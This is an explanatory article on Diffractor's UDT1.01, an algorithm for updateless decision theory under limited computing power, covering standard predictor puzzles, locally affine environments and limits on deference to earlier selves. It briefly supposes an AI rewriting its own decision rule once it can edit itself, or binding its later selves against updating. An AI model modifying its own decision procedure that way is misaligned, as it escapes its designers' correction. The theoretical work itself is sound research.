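# Diffractor's UDT1.01: updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power

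## What problem does UDT1.01 try to solve?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. In the standard account, the agent observes something, revises its beliefs, and takes the action with the best expected result under them. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, leaves out the revision. The agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might see. The two methods agree in most ordinary cases, but they differ when other people or machines can predict the agent and adjust their behaviour to the prediction.

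Updateless decision theory defines good choice but doesn't give a procedure that any real agent could carry out. In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to develop an algorithm for agents with limited computing power. Diffractor is the pen name of Alex Appel, who had earlier developed infra-Bayesianism, a related decision framework, with Vanessa Kosoy. He joined Abram Demski and Martín Soto, who were trying to define updateless choice precisely enough to prove things about it. By his own account, he did not quite succeed, but he produced several new ideas and the outline of an algorithm.

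Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, and published five between 27 March and 18 April 2024. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the reference entry on the forum LessWrong, still listed no sixth post in May 2026. In November 2026, the forum's page for *UDT1.01* still listed an algorithm as planned for the eighth post.

### Choosing as if before the evidence

Vladimir Nesov introduced the best-known test case, counterfactual mugging, in March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people almost without error, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for 10 dollars. On heads, it gives you 100 dollars, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains all this to you. An agent that updates on seeing tails expects only to lose 10 dollars by paying, so it refuses. Judged from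 before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10 = 45 dollars more on average than a policy of refusing, so an updateless agent pays. Seeing tails tells this agent which situation it is in, but it still counts the heads branch when it compares policies.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) uses the same case, with larger stakes, as its first example. It treats the agent as a program that works out what would follow if its own code returned "pay" on this input. Omega's prediction depends on the same code, so it would probably be "pay" too, which is how paying on tails can be connected to what happens on heads.

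The two leading rival theories are causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which also treats the action as evidence about the world. Followers of both refuse to pay Omega, yet would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a causal decision theorist who commits to paying if asked before Omega scans them, but refuses if asked after the scan, even with the coin still in the air. Agents whose earlier and later selves disagree in this way have a reason to bind or rewrite themselves, which is why the subject interests people who think about AI design. Diffractor argues that work on a decision rule is wasted if an AI would replace the rule as soon as it could edit itself. The disagreement depends on the agent being sure that it is not the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction. If it takes that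 possibility seriously, both theories can also recommend paying.

Updateless agents do not always pay. In XOR blackmail, your house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost 10,000 dollars to remove. Omega sends you a letter after predicting that either your house has termites or you will send Omega 100 dollars, but not both. Once you have the letter, paying seems good because everyone who gets the letter and pays has a house without termites. But an updateless agent chooses its policy by the losses it would expect before any letter arrives. Paying does not change the chance of termites, so the expected repair bill is 100 dollars under either policy. Someone with a policy of paying also gets the letter whenever the house has no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time, and so expects to lose another 99 dollars, for a total of 199. Someone with a policy of refusing gets the letter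 only when there are termites and expects to lose only the 100 dollars in repairs.

The third standard case is Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert, and Omega will drive you to town only if it predicts that you will pay 10,000 dollars once you are there. An updating agent would see no reason to pay once in town, because it would already have had the ride. Omega predicts this and leaves the agent in the desert.

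These cases give Diffractor his vocabulary for what a decision can influence:

- Causal effects are the ordinary ones, on the agent's future. They include the reactions of others who have seen, or guessed, what the agent did.
- Retrocausal effects fall on the agent's past, by way of a prediction. The hitchhiker got the ride because of what he does in town, and the blackmailed householder got the letter because of how he answers it.
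- Acausal effects fall on branches the agent is not in, again by way of a prediction. Paying on tails earns the 100 dollars on heads.

Retrocausal effects arise because a predictor worked out the decision beforehand and acted on the result, not because anything travels backwards in time. An agent may want to use these effects to make the situation it is in more probable, as the hitchhiker does, or less probable, as the householder does.

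### One action or a whole policy

Under Dai's first version, UDT1.0, the agent chooses, in each situation, the action with the highest expected utility as judged before any observation. Under the later version, UDT1.1, it chooses the best whole policy at the start and then follows it. McAllister (2011) formalized the difference in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. When an agent running UDT1.0 receives an input X, it estimates M(X, Y, E) for each possible output Y, which is the probability that events would take the course E if it answered X with Y. It then returns the Y that maximizes the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all courses of events, where U is its utility function. An agent running UDT1.1 instead estimates M(f, E), where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. It finds the best f before it looks at X, and then returns f(X).

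The two versions can give different answers even with only two situations. *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of 10 or 20 dollars. That person also simulates what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. Asking for 20 dollars is action 1, asking for 10 dollars is action 0, and utility is scaled so that 20 dollars is worth 1. The utility is then 1 if the agent plays action 1 in both situations, 0.5 if it plays action 0 in both, and 0 otherwise.

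Suppose the self who sees heads expects the self who would see tails to play action 1 with probability q. Action 1 is then worth q and action 0 is worth 0.5 × (1 − q), so action 1 is better only when q is above 1/3. If each self gives the other less than a 1/3 chance of playing action 1, both play action 0, which confirms their expectations, and they score 0.5 instead of 1. An agent running UDT1.1 avoids this because it compares the four possible policies, which score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, and takes the best.

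Dai at first assumed that making good individual choices would produce a good policy, because copies of one algorithm are correlated with each other. In February 2010 he published a case where this can fail. Two copies of the agent, one given the input 1 and the other the input 2, each choose A or B, and each receives 10 dollars only if the choices differ. The copies run the same code on different inputs, so one copy's output doesn't determine the other's, and a copy that considers only its own choice can't ensure that the two differ. The agent can ensure this by choosing a mapping from inputs to choices, such as "A on 1, B on 2".

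Diffractor treats the general problem as a game whose players are the agent's selves in its various situations, all with the same utility function. Two selves stuck at action 0 are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing only its own choice. Sharing a goal does not guarantee that the players find the best equilibrium. With four situations and two actions in each, there are 16 possible policies, and Omega could assign any payoff to each. Someone has to coordinate the selves, and in UDT1.1 the self at the start does this.

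### What the best policy costs

To measure how hard that job is, Diffractor sets up a small formal world with a finite set O of observations, a finite set A of actions, and a horizon of n steps. At each step the agent receives an observation and then may act. A history h is a finite string of observations, so the histories form a tree that branches |O| ways at every step. The agent has to choose at every history shorter than n. A policy π gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every such history. The utility function U gives each complete history a number between 0 and 1.

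The unusual part is the environment. In most models of learning, the next observation depends on what the agent has seen and done so far. Here the environment e takes the agent's whole policy together with the current history and returns a probability for each possible next observation:

e : Π × O^(<n) → ΔO

Π is the set of all policies, O^(<n) the set of histories shorter than n, and ΔO the set of probability distributions over observations. A policy-selection environment can represent a predictor like Omega because the probability of an observation can depend on the whole policy. In counterfactual mugging, the chance of seeing "100 dollars" after "heads" depends on what the policy prescribes after "tails", a history that doesn't occur in this branch. A policy π and an environment e together fix the probability of every complete history, and Diffractor writes this distribution as π⋈e. UDT1.1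 chooses the π that maximizes the expected value of U under π⋈e.

Carrying out that line quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows. There are about |O|^n situations and |A| choices in each, so there are about |A|^(|O|^n) policies to score. With two observations and two actions, a horizon of three steps gives 7 situations and 128 policies. Five steps give 31 situations and more than two billion policies. Ten steps give 1,023 situations and roughly 10^308 policies, far more than any computer could list. The exponent grows exponentially, so the running time is double-exponential in the length of the history.

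The description of the environment is just as large. It needs a probability for every combination of policy, history and next observation, or about |O| × |O|^n × |A|^(|O|^n) numbers in total. Although UDT1.1 is called "updateless", the agent has all this data about its world before it observes anything, and the theory does not explain how the agent got it.

The agent must do all this planning when it knows the least it ever will about both mathematics and the world. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The logical inductor, a later algorithm, partly solves this problem. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among computable traders, in which no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits. Its probabilities improve the longer it runs, so it is of little help to an agent that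 has to fix its policy at the start.

In general, a cleverer search can't find the best policy faster than trying policies one by one. For any policy π, one can construct an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to every other agent. Near misses score as badly as everything else, so ruling out wrong policies gives no clue about which of the remaining ones is right, and the search has to go through half the list on average. This argument assumes that the agent investigates its environment by scoring policies. Given a short description of such an environment, the agent might be able to read the winning policy from it. But an arbitrary environment has no short description, only the double-exponential table, and reading the table takes as long as the search.

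### Why the class of environments has to shrink

Diffractor thinks perverse environments are the main reason that more than a decade of work on updateless decision theory produced so little that anyone could compute. His explanation comes from learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn and from how much data. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and wants to do well on average, while a learning theorist fixes a set of environments and wants one algorithm that eventually behaves well in all of them.

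For some sets no such algorithm exists. For example, a learner might have to predict a yes-or-no property of n-bit strings. If the property can be any function, there are 2^(2^n) candidates, and its values on the strings already examined give no clue to its values on the rest, so the learner needs nearly the whole table of 2^n entries. The number of examples required may grow only polynomially with n if the property belongs to a suitably restricted family. More generally, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does well everywhere without some restriction on what might be true.

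The set of all policy-selection environments is even richer than the set of all such functions. To do well across it, an agent would have to learn which predictors exist, how accurate they are, which commitments help, and which lock in stupid decisions for a long time. It couldn't rely on any regularity to learn this, because the set also contains environments that break that regularity. The agent therefore needs a smaller class of environments with structure it can exploit. Diffractor proposes locally affine environments, in which changing the action probabilities in one situation shifts the probability of each observation by an amount that does not depend on the rest of the policy.

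Infra-Bayesianism already offers the kind of guarantee learning theorists want. The agent holds a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* (Diffractor, 2024) explains that each environment in the set can be an ordinary one that reacts only to actions. The worst environment can still depend on the policy, so the agent plans as if against an opponent who has seen its whole policy. This captures some problems that involve predictors.

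An obvious objection to the learning approach is that an agent that learns which environment it is in is updating, which updateless decision theory was supposed to avoid. Diffractor replies that this objection is persuasive because the prior is left vague. People speak of "a prior over policy-selection environments" without writing one down, and so assume that it already contains whatever the agent needs to know about predictors and payoffs. He also predicts that any prior found to have good properties will put most of its weight on some restricted, learnable class of environments.

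Half of the reasoning behind that prediction is solid, since an algorithm that converges to optimal behaviour in every environment of a set also does so in any probabilistic mixture of them. He is less sure of the other half, that fast learning under a prior requires an underlying learnable class, and he allows that it may fail depending on how learnability is defined. The complaint also remains partly valid, because an agent that has to experiment to discover who is predicting it cannot have settled its whole policy before the experiments.

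The best policy is still hard to find in a smaller class, so Diffractor also settles for less than the best. His algorithm stays close to UDT1.0. The agent improves on the policy it expects to follow, one situation at a time, and coordination between branches is no longer guaranteed. Like the two selves who each ask for 10 dollars, the agent can end up with a policy that no single change would improve, even though a better policy exists.

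## Which simplifying assumptions make the problem smaller, and can an early mistake bind the agent forever?

An agent that improves its policy one situation at a time does best when the effect of each choice does not depend on its other choices. For example, to maximize f(x) + g(y), one can choose the best x and the best y separately. Similarly, in the linear games of game theory, each player's utility is a weighted sum with one term for each player's action, so the effect of one action on that utility does not depend on the other actions. Diffractor looked for policy-selection environments with a similar structure and arrived at local affineness.

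### Locally affine environments

An affine function is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. Here the inputs are the agent's action probabilities in all its situations. An environment e is strong locally affine if, for every history h, the function that takes a policy π to the distribution e(h, π) over the next observation is affine. With two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1, this means that the probability of observing 1 after a history b is

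c_b + Σ s_b(b′) × π(b′)

The sum runs over all situations b′, where π(b′) is the probability that the agent plays action 1 at b′. The term c_b is a constant, and the weight s_b(b′) does not change with the policy.

Counterfactual mugging fits this definition. After heads, the probability of receiving 100 dollars equals the probability that the agent would pay after tails, so tails has a weight of 1 and every other situation has a weight of 0. The game in which two selves must both ask for 20 dollars does not fit, because if they ask with probabilities p and q, the chance of getting the money is pq, so the effect of raising p depends on q.

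Differentiation can still give an affine approximation of such a game. The agent picks a default policy, works out how fast each observation's probability changes as the policy moves away from that default, and replaces the environment with the affine function that has those slopes. This works for any environment whose probabilities vary smoothly with the policy. If both selves ask for 20 dollars with probability 0.9 by default, the approximation to pq is 0.9p + 0.9q − 0.81. It is accurate near the default, giving 0.99 at p = q = 1, where the true value is 1. But at p = q = 0 it gives −0.81, which is not a probability. Diffractor therefore also defines a weaker class, locally affine environments, in which the function is affine and its outputs sum to 1, but individual outputs may be negative or greater than 1.

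A bad default makes the approximation misleading. If both selves are certain to ask for 10 dollars, then p and q are 0, both slopes are 0, and the approximation gives no chance of 20 dollars under any policy. An agent relying on it would never notice the better equilibrium.

The agent's description of its world becomes much shorter, because it no longer needs an entry for every policy, only for the effect of each situation on each other situation. Linear algebra offers a similar saving. There are k^m functions from a set of m elements to a set of k elements, but k × m numbers are enough to specify a linear map from m dimensions to k. The table gives approximate sizes for a actions, o observations and n steps.

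| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed | With a = o = 2 and n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The next observation for every history and every policy | o^(n+1) × a^(o^n) | 2^1035 |
| The effect of every situation on every other situation | a × o^(2n+1) | 2^22 |
| The effect of every situation on expected utility | a × o^n | 2^11 |

The first number has 312 digits, the second is about 4.2 million, and the third is 2,048. Local affineness thus turns a double-exponential description into an exponential one. The further drop to 2^11 depends on an idea Diffractor took from infra-Bayesianism.

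### Keeping a summary of the other branches

An ordinary Bayesian who observes h discards every branch in which h did not occur. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps a summary of those branches. After h, it replaces each environment in its set with three things:

- The probability of reaching h. This captures retrocausal effects.
- The environment from h onwards. This captures causal effects.
- The expected utility from branches where h did not occur, which is their probability times the average utility in them. This captures acausal effects.

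To score an action, the agent multiplies the expected utility from h onwards by the probability of reaching h and adds the contribution of the other branches. It then picks the action whose worst score across the set is highest. For the summary, it needs to know what its policy does in the other branches, but not what it will do after h.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa, gives a small example of why the other branches matter. An agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the face correctly and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent's policy is to say "tails" on tails, but the coin lands heads. If the agent considers only what comes next, both answers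 have a worst case of 0, so they seem equally good. But the tails branch adds 0.5 to the expected score in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. With that branch included, "heads" scores 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better worst case. The agent would have ranked the answers the same way before the toss. This is an example of dynamic consistency, which means that an earlier self never wants to bind the choices of a later one.

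The environments in the set react only to actions, so Diffractor and Kosoy represent counterfactual mugging with two environments, one for each prediction Omega might have made. They give the agent an unlimited reward, which they call Nirvana, if it ever acts contrary to the prediction, so the worst case is always an environment in which Omega predicted correctly.

Suppose the coin has landed tails, which has probability ½ in both environments. In the first environment, Omega predicted that the agent would pay, so the heads branch contributes ½ × 100 = 50 dollars. In the second, Omega predicted refusal, so the heads branch contributes nothing. Paying scores 50 − ½ × 10 = 45 in the first environment and an unlimited amount in the second, so its worst case is 45. Refusing scores an unlimited amount in the first and 0 in the second, so its worst case is 0. The agent therefore pays, with the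 same 45-dollar advantage it would have calculated before the toss. Without the contribution from heads, paying would have a worst case of −5, and the agent would refuse.

The method does not handle every problem with a predictor. If an infallible driver wrongly expected the hitchhiker to refuse to pay, the hitchhiker would never reach town and could never prove the prediction wrong, so his worst case is death in the desert whichever policy he has. Brittany Gelb's newer introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, treats several of the standard puzzles as repeated problems. Its part on these puzzles, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, gives a sufficient condition, called pseudocausality, under which an infra-Bayesian agent can approximate the best decision.

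*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives newer results on how fast such agents learn. It bounds an agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of the best amount it could have guaranteed in the worst case. The upper and lower bounds differ, but they are close enough to determine which sets of hypotheses allow regret to grow more slowly than some power of time with an exponent below 1. The results do not consider how much computing power the agent needs, and they were not proved for UDT1.01.

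The infra-Bayesian update is useful for UDT1.01 because it lets a few totals replace a detailed account of the other branches. An agent may have found that refusing to reveal secrets tends to help it, even when revealing one looks like a good idea, but be unable to list the situations that benefit. For each action in each future situation, it can then store one number, the effect on present expected utility of playing that action with slightly higher probability. Expected utility is not generally affine in the policy, even when the observation probabilities are, so the agent has to differentiate at its default policy here too.

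Diffractor's count of a × o^n is approximate, and he says it may be missing a constant factor. With two observations, the total still roughly doubles with each step. He suggests that an agent could reduce it to polynomial size by grouping similar situations into a manageable number of bins, but he does not know a principled way to group them.

### When an earlier self's interests decide

An agent that acts on what it would have wanted at the start risks being bound by the judgment it had when it knew least. To study this risk, Diffractor defines the influence measure m_b of a situation b. For each situation b′, m_b(b′) is the absolute value of the weight s_b(b′). If m_b(b′) is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 at b′ changes the probability of the next observation after b by 3 percentage points. The sign of s_b(b′) indicates only which observation becomes more likely.

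Let μ(b) be the probability of reaching b according to the agent's baseline beliefs. Since utility lies between 0 and 1, a choice at b′ can change overall expected utility through its effect at b by at most about μ(b) × m_b(b′). The ordinary consequences of the choice arise only if the agent reaches b′, so they can change expected utility by at most μ(b′). For the self at the start, μ(b) is 1. As a rule of thumb, the starting self's interests therefore tend to govern a choice at b′ when the choice's influence on the start exceeds μ(b′).

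Suppose the agent's observations are fair coin flips and its choice in some situation has an influence of 0.03 on the start. After five flips, any particular history has a probability of 1/32, or about 0.031, so the agent's present concerns narrowly outweigh those of its starting self. After six flips, the probability is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the starting self's concerns outweigh the present ones. An influence that stays constant will eventually dominate, because each history becomes less probable as it gets longer.

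The rule compares the most that could be at stake on each side rather than the actual stakes. In counterfactual mugging, tails has an influence of 1 on heads, and heads and tails each have a probability of ½, so the rule gives a tie. The agent pays because the 100 dollars it could gain on heads is more than the 10 it would lose on tails. A full calculation would also add up the effects on all other situations, weighted by their probabilities, which Diffractor admits is messy.

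### A limit on deference

Strong local affineness limits total influence. The proof is short when there are two actions and two observations. Let S⁺ be the sum of the positive weights for a situation b, and S⁻ the total size of the negative ones. A policy that plays action 1 exactly where the weight is positive makes the probability of observing 1 after b equal to c_b + S⁺, which cannot exceed 1. A policy that plays action 1 exactly where the weight is negative makes this probability c_b − S⁻, which cannot be below 0. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives S⁺ + S⁻ ≤ 1, so the total influence on b is at most 1.

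The agent therefore rarely has to defer to any one earlier self. It counts as deferring to b each time it reaches a situation b′ where m_b(b′) is greater than μ(b′). The expected number of deferrals is the sum of μ(b′) over all such situations, which is no more than the sum of m_b(b′), and so at most 1. However, this bound applies to each earlier self separately, and an agent that runs for a long time has many earlier selves.

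The perverse environment that Diffractor used to show how hard it is to find the best policy breaks this limit. In a ten-step version, the first observation is good only if the agent would take the prescribed action in all 1,023 situations. If the agent randomizes, the chance of a good observation is the product of its probabilities of taking the prescribed action in each situation. The linear approximation at the prescribed policy is 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of deviating in each situation. Each situation therefore has an influence of 1 on the start, for a total of 1,023. For an agent that deviates everywhere, the approximation gives a "probability" of −1,022. The approximation is locally affine but not strong locally affine.

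An agent that believes in this environment never abandons its first plan. The influence on the start is at least as great as the probability of any situation, so more data about its own branch does not change its mind. It also cannot observe what a deviation would have done to the other branches. Diffractor requires total influence to stay at or below 1, which limits how much such an untestable belief can affect the agent's choices. The trap also depends on the default policy. If the default chooses every action by coin toss, each situation has an influence of only 2^−1022, so the trap works only on an agent that already expects to comply almost everywhere.

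The limit applies on average, and the agent may still defer forever on unlikely histories. Suppose the observations are fair coin flips, and a history of k heads in a row has an influence of 1/(k(k + 1)) on the start. These influences add up to 1 over all k, which the limit allows. But from the fifth flip on, each influence exceeds the history's probability of 1/2^k, so an agent that saw only heads would keep deferring to its starting self.

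Diffractor therefore proposes a condition on the long run. For every infinite history h and every earlier situation b,

limsup (n → ∞) of (1/n) × Σ m_b(h_i) / μ(h_i) = 0

where h_i stands for the first i observations of h and the sum runs from i = 0 to n. The long-run average of influence divided by probability has to fall to zero. Every deferral adds more than 1 to the sum, so the share of steps at which the agent defers to b must also fall to zero. An agent that met the condition would outgrow any finite number of foolish earlier selves. Total influence could even be infinite, provided it was spread thinly enough.

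A weaker variant requires the condition to hold only with probability 1, and strong locally affine environments satisfy it if μ is the true distribution. The expected sum of the ratios along a history equals the total influence on b, which is at most 1. The sum is therefore finite with probability 1, so the sum divided by n goes to zero as n grows. This guarantee does not apply to an agent whose beliefs about μ are badly wrong.

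### Paying forever on one coin flip

Abram Demski raised a similar worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024). In his version of counterfactual mugging, Omega returns every week to ask for another 100 dollars because the same coin flip landed tails. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid 10,000 dollars for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The calculation is the same every week, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for giving up so much money to benefit a world that never existed.

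Diffractor's long-run condition does not stop these payments. Each week's choice on tails affects a different week's payment on heads, so no single situation receives a total influence of more than 1. The agent keeps paying forever, each time for the sake of a different situation. Stopping the payments would require limiting the influence between whole branches.

The limit does help with another of Demski's examples, Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 50 per cent chance of ending up among lizards who richly reward agents for behaving as if they updated. An updateless agent on Earth may then refuse every counterfactual mugging to raise its expected reward from the lizards. If the reward is a single yes-or-no event in a strong locally affine environment, its probability can rise by at most 1 in total across all the choices on Earth. With a thousand muggings, each refusal could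 add only a thousandth on average. If the lizards rewarded only a perfect record, this would be another case of the one-policy trap. Discussing the essay, Demski conceded that worlds with opposite demands might partly cancel out, but he still expected imaginary worlds to dominate many decisions unless someone had designed the prior to prevent it.

Demski considers two remedies. In the first, Eventual Learning, the agent applies updateless decision theory at time t with the beliefs it had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Every fact eventually enters the beliefs it acts on, so it eventually accepts that the coin landed tails and stops paying. The second remedy, which is closer to Diffractor's approach, keeps the decision theory unchanged and allows only priors with limited connections between branches. Demski asks when ordinary updateless choice is compatible with learning,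 and he credits Diffractor with at least some progress on the question.

Both remedies have a drawback. An agent's earlier self might want to prevent it from eventually updating. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave their own decision rule alone either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

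The objection to limiting the prior is that the world might contain unlimited connections between branches, and the agent would then be wrong about it. Demski concedes that nothing in reality rules out his endless mugging. He compares the limit to the common assumption in learning theory that an environment has no fatal traps, which may be false, but without which an agent cannot safely explore and learn. He also suspects that agents with limited computing power might satisfy some such limit automatically, because they can believe in only finitely many specific connections at once. But Diffractor found that logical inductors do not keep influence bounded, so limited computing power is not enough by itself.

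Demski also explores a compromise, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, in which the agent's versions in the two branches bargain with each other. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with 500 dollars. An agent maximizing expected money would pay every time, since each payment gains 4,950 dollars on average. Demski instead uses a rule from bargaining theory and maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth in the two branches. Paying twice leaves 20,500 dollars on heads and 300 on tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying five times gives zero because the agent ends with nothing on tails, so the best policy under this rule is to pay twice and then refuse. Demski calls the analysis a toy, because the agent in the tails branch gains nothing from this bargain and would have no reason to accept it unless it were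 part of a larger one.

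## What does UDT1.01 tell an agent to do, and when should it defer to its past self?

Even in a locally affine environment, expected utility need not be affine in the agent's action probabilities. Diffractor illustrates this with a toy problem called the Surprise Game. The agent can take a safe reward worth 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting earns 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of choosing to fight.

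Both probabilities are affine in p, so the environment is locally affine. But the agent wins only if it fights and the monster is unprepared, which means multiplying p by 1 − p. Expected utility is therefore

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent that never fights gets 0.5, and one that always fights gets 0. In larger games of this kind, the formula becomes a long polynomial in many action probabilities, and maximizing it again requires the search that made UDT1.1 infeasible.

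### One step uphill

The agent starts from the policy it expects to follow and works out which action would raise expected utility if it played that action slightly more often. An agent doing ordinary gradient ascent would then shift its policy slightly in that direction and repeat. This can end at a local peak, because the agent doesn't search for the highest point overall. Diffractor hopes it will usually end somewhere good, because similar methods work well in practice on problems with very many dimensions, but doesn't prove it.

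He then proposes a cruder rule that he calls "really dumb gradient ascent". The agent computes the slope once and plays the favoured action with probability 1. In the Surprise Game, the slope is 0.5 − 2p, so an agent that predicts p = 0.1 finds a slope of 0.3 and fights. If it predicts p = 0.4, the slope is −0.3 and it plays safe.

The rule doesn't make the agent overshoot, because an accurate prediction has to take the rule into account. If the agent kept predicting a value below 1/4, it would fight every time, and if it kept predicting a value above 1/4, it would never fight. Either way, the prediction would be wrong. Accurate predictions therefore have to hover around 1/4, and the agent fights about a quarter of the time without needing random numbers. Diffractor has a logical inductor in mind as the predictor, since its traders would profit from correcting any lasting error.

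A simpler predictor produces the same frequency. Suppose the agent sets p to the share of past rounds in which it fought, and fights whenever p is 1/4 or less. It fights in round 1, which makes p equal to 1. It then plays safe in rounds 2, 3 and 4, as p falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and fights again in round 5.

An opponent that spotted this pattern could be ready for every fight. Diffractor doesn't discuss such an opponent, but a monster that foresees each choice would win every fight, so an agent that fights a quarter of the time would average ¾ × 0.5 = 3/8, less than the 0.5 it would get by always playing safe. The agent gets the slope wrong because it believes that the monster responds only to how often it fights. If it understood the monster, it would calculate a utility of 0.5 × (1 − p) and never fight. An agent with a real source of randomness could keep its individual choices hidden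 and still get 9/16 from a monster that knew only the odds. The one-step rule can replace randomness only if opponents are no better at predicting the agent than the agent is at predicting itself.

### Observations that no plan covers

To apply the rule, the agent has to predict its own policy and estimate what each action would do. It gets these numbers by thinking, and different numbers would change how it acts, so Diffractor counts them as observations too. An observation is plannable if the agent can write a response to it in advance, and unplanned if it can't or didn't. Histories are plannable. An example of an unplanned observation is the agent's estimate of how much its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war.

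The agent could try to plan for the results of its own thinking as well, by adding a policy entry for each possible result. The ten-step world with two observations has 1,023 situations, but it would have about 5.4 trillion if thinking could produce any of ten results at each step. To fill in the new entries, the agent would need further estimates, such as how its action after estimating an influence of 0.03 affects its prospects in the case where it estimates −0.02 instead. Making these estimates takes more thinking, whose results the larger policy doesn't cover, and enlarging the policy again raises the same problem. The agent can't put everything into its prior either, because working out what a rich prior implies also takes long computations with unplanned results.

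The agent's selves also no longer share a view of the world. In Diffractor's original model, every self knew how the environment responded to each policy. Now each self has only an epistemic state, made up of its current estimates of expected utilities, of its own policy, and of how its actions influence observations elsewhere. Selves that have thought about different things may disagree and work against each other. An earlier self cannot predict the results of a later self's calculations, so the later self's behaviour looks partly random to it.

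Fixing every action at the start would avoid these disagreements, but it would also waste what the agent learns. Let x be something the agent might find out, y its action, and f(x, y) the resulting utility. Then

E[max_y f(x, y)] ≥ max_y E[f(x, y)]

The left side is the expected utility of an agent that learns x before choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of an agent that chooses before learning x. For example, if the agent gets utility 1 for correctly naming the side a fair coin landed on and 0 otherwise, the left side is 1 and the right side is ½.

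A lookup table such as "say heads on heads, and tails on tails" also earns 1. So if the agent knows f and can list every x, it can do as well by planning in advance as by choosing later. Planning can do better when a predictor makes the odds of x depend on the plan, as in counterfactual mugging. But to find a good plan in such cases, the agent has to know how the odds depend on the plan, and it may need to experiment to find out. Diffractor concludes that "we're going to have to learn how to act like we aren't learning".

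Diffractor gives up on complete updatelessness and sets a lower standard. In every plannable situation, the agent should do at least as well by using its unplanned observations as by committing to any action based on plannable information alone. If an agent expects to do worse by thinking than by following a rigid commitment, something is wrong with how it thinks.

### A claim about small improvements

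UDT1.01 is meant to meet this standard. Diffractor first tried to write the algorithm directly, an attempt he now calls cringeworthy. He then applied the one-step rule to the choice of algorithm. At a history h, the agent could run any algorithm that takes its epistemic state and returns an action, or choose among several at random. A metapolicy π gives the probability of running each algorithm at every history. Diffractor asked which algorithm an agent should run slightly more often at h, and worked through the equations to get UDT1.01.

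Diffractor's result holds for every metapolicy π, history h and rival algorithm A. If the agent replaces a small share of what π does at h with UDT1.01, it does at least as well as if it had replaced the same share with A. UDT1.01 is mostly the one-step rule again. The agent uses its current estimates to find the action most worth playing a little more often, then plays it.

The five published posts don't include the proof or a full list of its assumptions. Diffractor describes the assumptions as "concerningly strong" and promises to discuss them later. Until he does, nobody else can check the result or tell which environments it covers.

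Even if the result is correct, it does not guarantee the best policy, because the action UDT1.01 selects depends on what the agent expects its other selves to do. If two selves each expect the other to ask for 10 dollars instead of 20, UDT1.01 asks for 10 in both situations, and no rival algorithm does better at the margin. Diffractor compares UDT1.01 to salt, arguing that if the best improvement to any meal is to replace a little of it with salt, then the best meal is a giant cube of salt. But salt is the same in every meal, while UDT1.01's choice of action varies with the agent's expectations.

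### Whose estimates to use

Diffractor also gives an argument for leaving decisions to later selves. Whatever action A the present self favours, the later self will choose an action that it rates at least as highly as A. If the agent's present estimate of A's value equals its expected later estimate, then waiting should be worth at least as much as choosing A now. Logical inductors satisfy that condition in the limit.

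The argument also assumes that the value of committing to A now is no higher than the value the agent expects to assign to A later if it waits. Diffractor calls this the most dubious step. The assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but can't predict what the agent will do later, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be biased.

UDT1.01 takes account of both the benefits of waiting and these exceptions. For each action, it adds up four groups of terms:

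| What the terms cover | Whose beliefs the agent uses | In the standard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Causal effects, on the agent's future | Its own present beliefs | The 10 dollars it loses by paying Omega |
| Retrocausal effects, on its past | Those of the past self that expects the present decision to affect it | The hitchhiker in the desert, waiting to hear whether he gets a ride |
| Acausal effects, on other branches | Those of the latest self that did not know which way things would go | The agent just before Omega tosses the coin |
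| A correction for undervalued commitments | Those of a past self that expected the later one to misjudge | An opponent who reacts only to early commitments |

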